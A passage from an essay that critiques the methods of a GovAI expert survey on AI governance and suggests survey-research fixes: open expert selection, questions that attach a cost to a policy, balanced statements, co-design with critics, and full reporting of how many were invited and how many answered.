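Survey researchers have dealt with most of these problems in other fields. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, expects its members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact wording of the questions, and how they chose and recruited respondents. GovAI met much of this standard. The table lists further steps that would answer each part of the objection.

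| Claim | What researchers could do and report |
|---|---|
| They choose who counts as an expert | Publish a rule for inclusion, invite nominations from critics, and give numbers invited and answering by sector |
| The statements carry no cost | Ask again with a delay, a price or a competing measure attached |
| Broad wording invites agreement | Offer concrete alternatives, and ask separately about good practice and legal duties |
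| They already favour regulation | Disclose funders and policy work, and write the questionnaire with a sceptic |
| Summaries exaggerate | Give the number invited, the number answering and the dissent wherever the headline figure appears |

The IPCC is an example of open selection. Governments and organisations nominate experts with standard information about their qualifications, and scientists then choose among the nominees, aiming for a balance of subjects, regions and institutions. Researchers with a small budget could invite everyone who has published a certain number of papers on AI governance, add people nominated by critics of the field, and report the two groups' answers separately. They would still have to decide what counts as a paper on AI governance, but readers could dispute that rule without guessing whom the researchers know.

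Testing whether support survives a policy's drawbacks is harder with a small sample. In a large poll, researchers can randomly give each half of the respondents a different version of a question. With 51 people, that method would detect only a very large difference. It would make more sense to ask each person whether they support a mandatory audit, whether they still would if it delayed a release by a month, and whether they still would if the delay were three months. The answers would show how long a delay has to be before support drops. A legislator could use that to choose between a two-week audit and a three-month one, whereas 98% agreement in principle doesn't help with the choice.

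Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Survey researchers reduce this effect by making respondents choose between opposing positions, such as requiring an independent audit or letting companies test their own models and publish the results. GovAI's 50 statements were all in favour of more precaution. Including a few against it, such as a statement that audits would give away too many secrets, would have shown whether respondents were judging each one on its merits.

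The AI Policy Institute wrote its September 2024 poll on SB 1047 with a critic of the bill, which is one way to deal with partisan researchers. A group such as GovAI could likewise invite Narayanan or an industry critic to help choose the statements and the invitation list, and agree with them beforehand on what result would count as disagreement.

The easiest improvement is to give the counts in the summary. GovAI researchers wrote "98% of AI governance experts" in their federal submission, where they could have written "50 of the 51 specialists who answered, out of 92 invited". The longer version takes up one more line in a press release, and it would have let a legislator's staff work out that the 50 were 54% of those invited.
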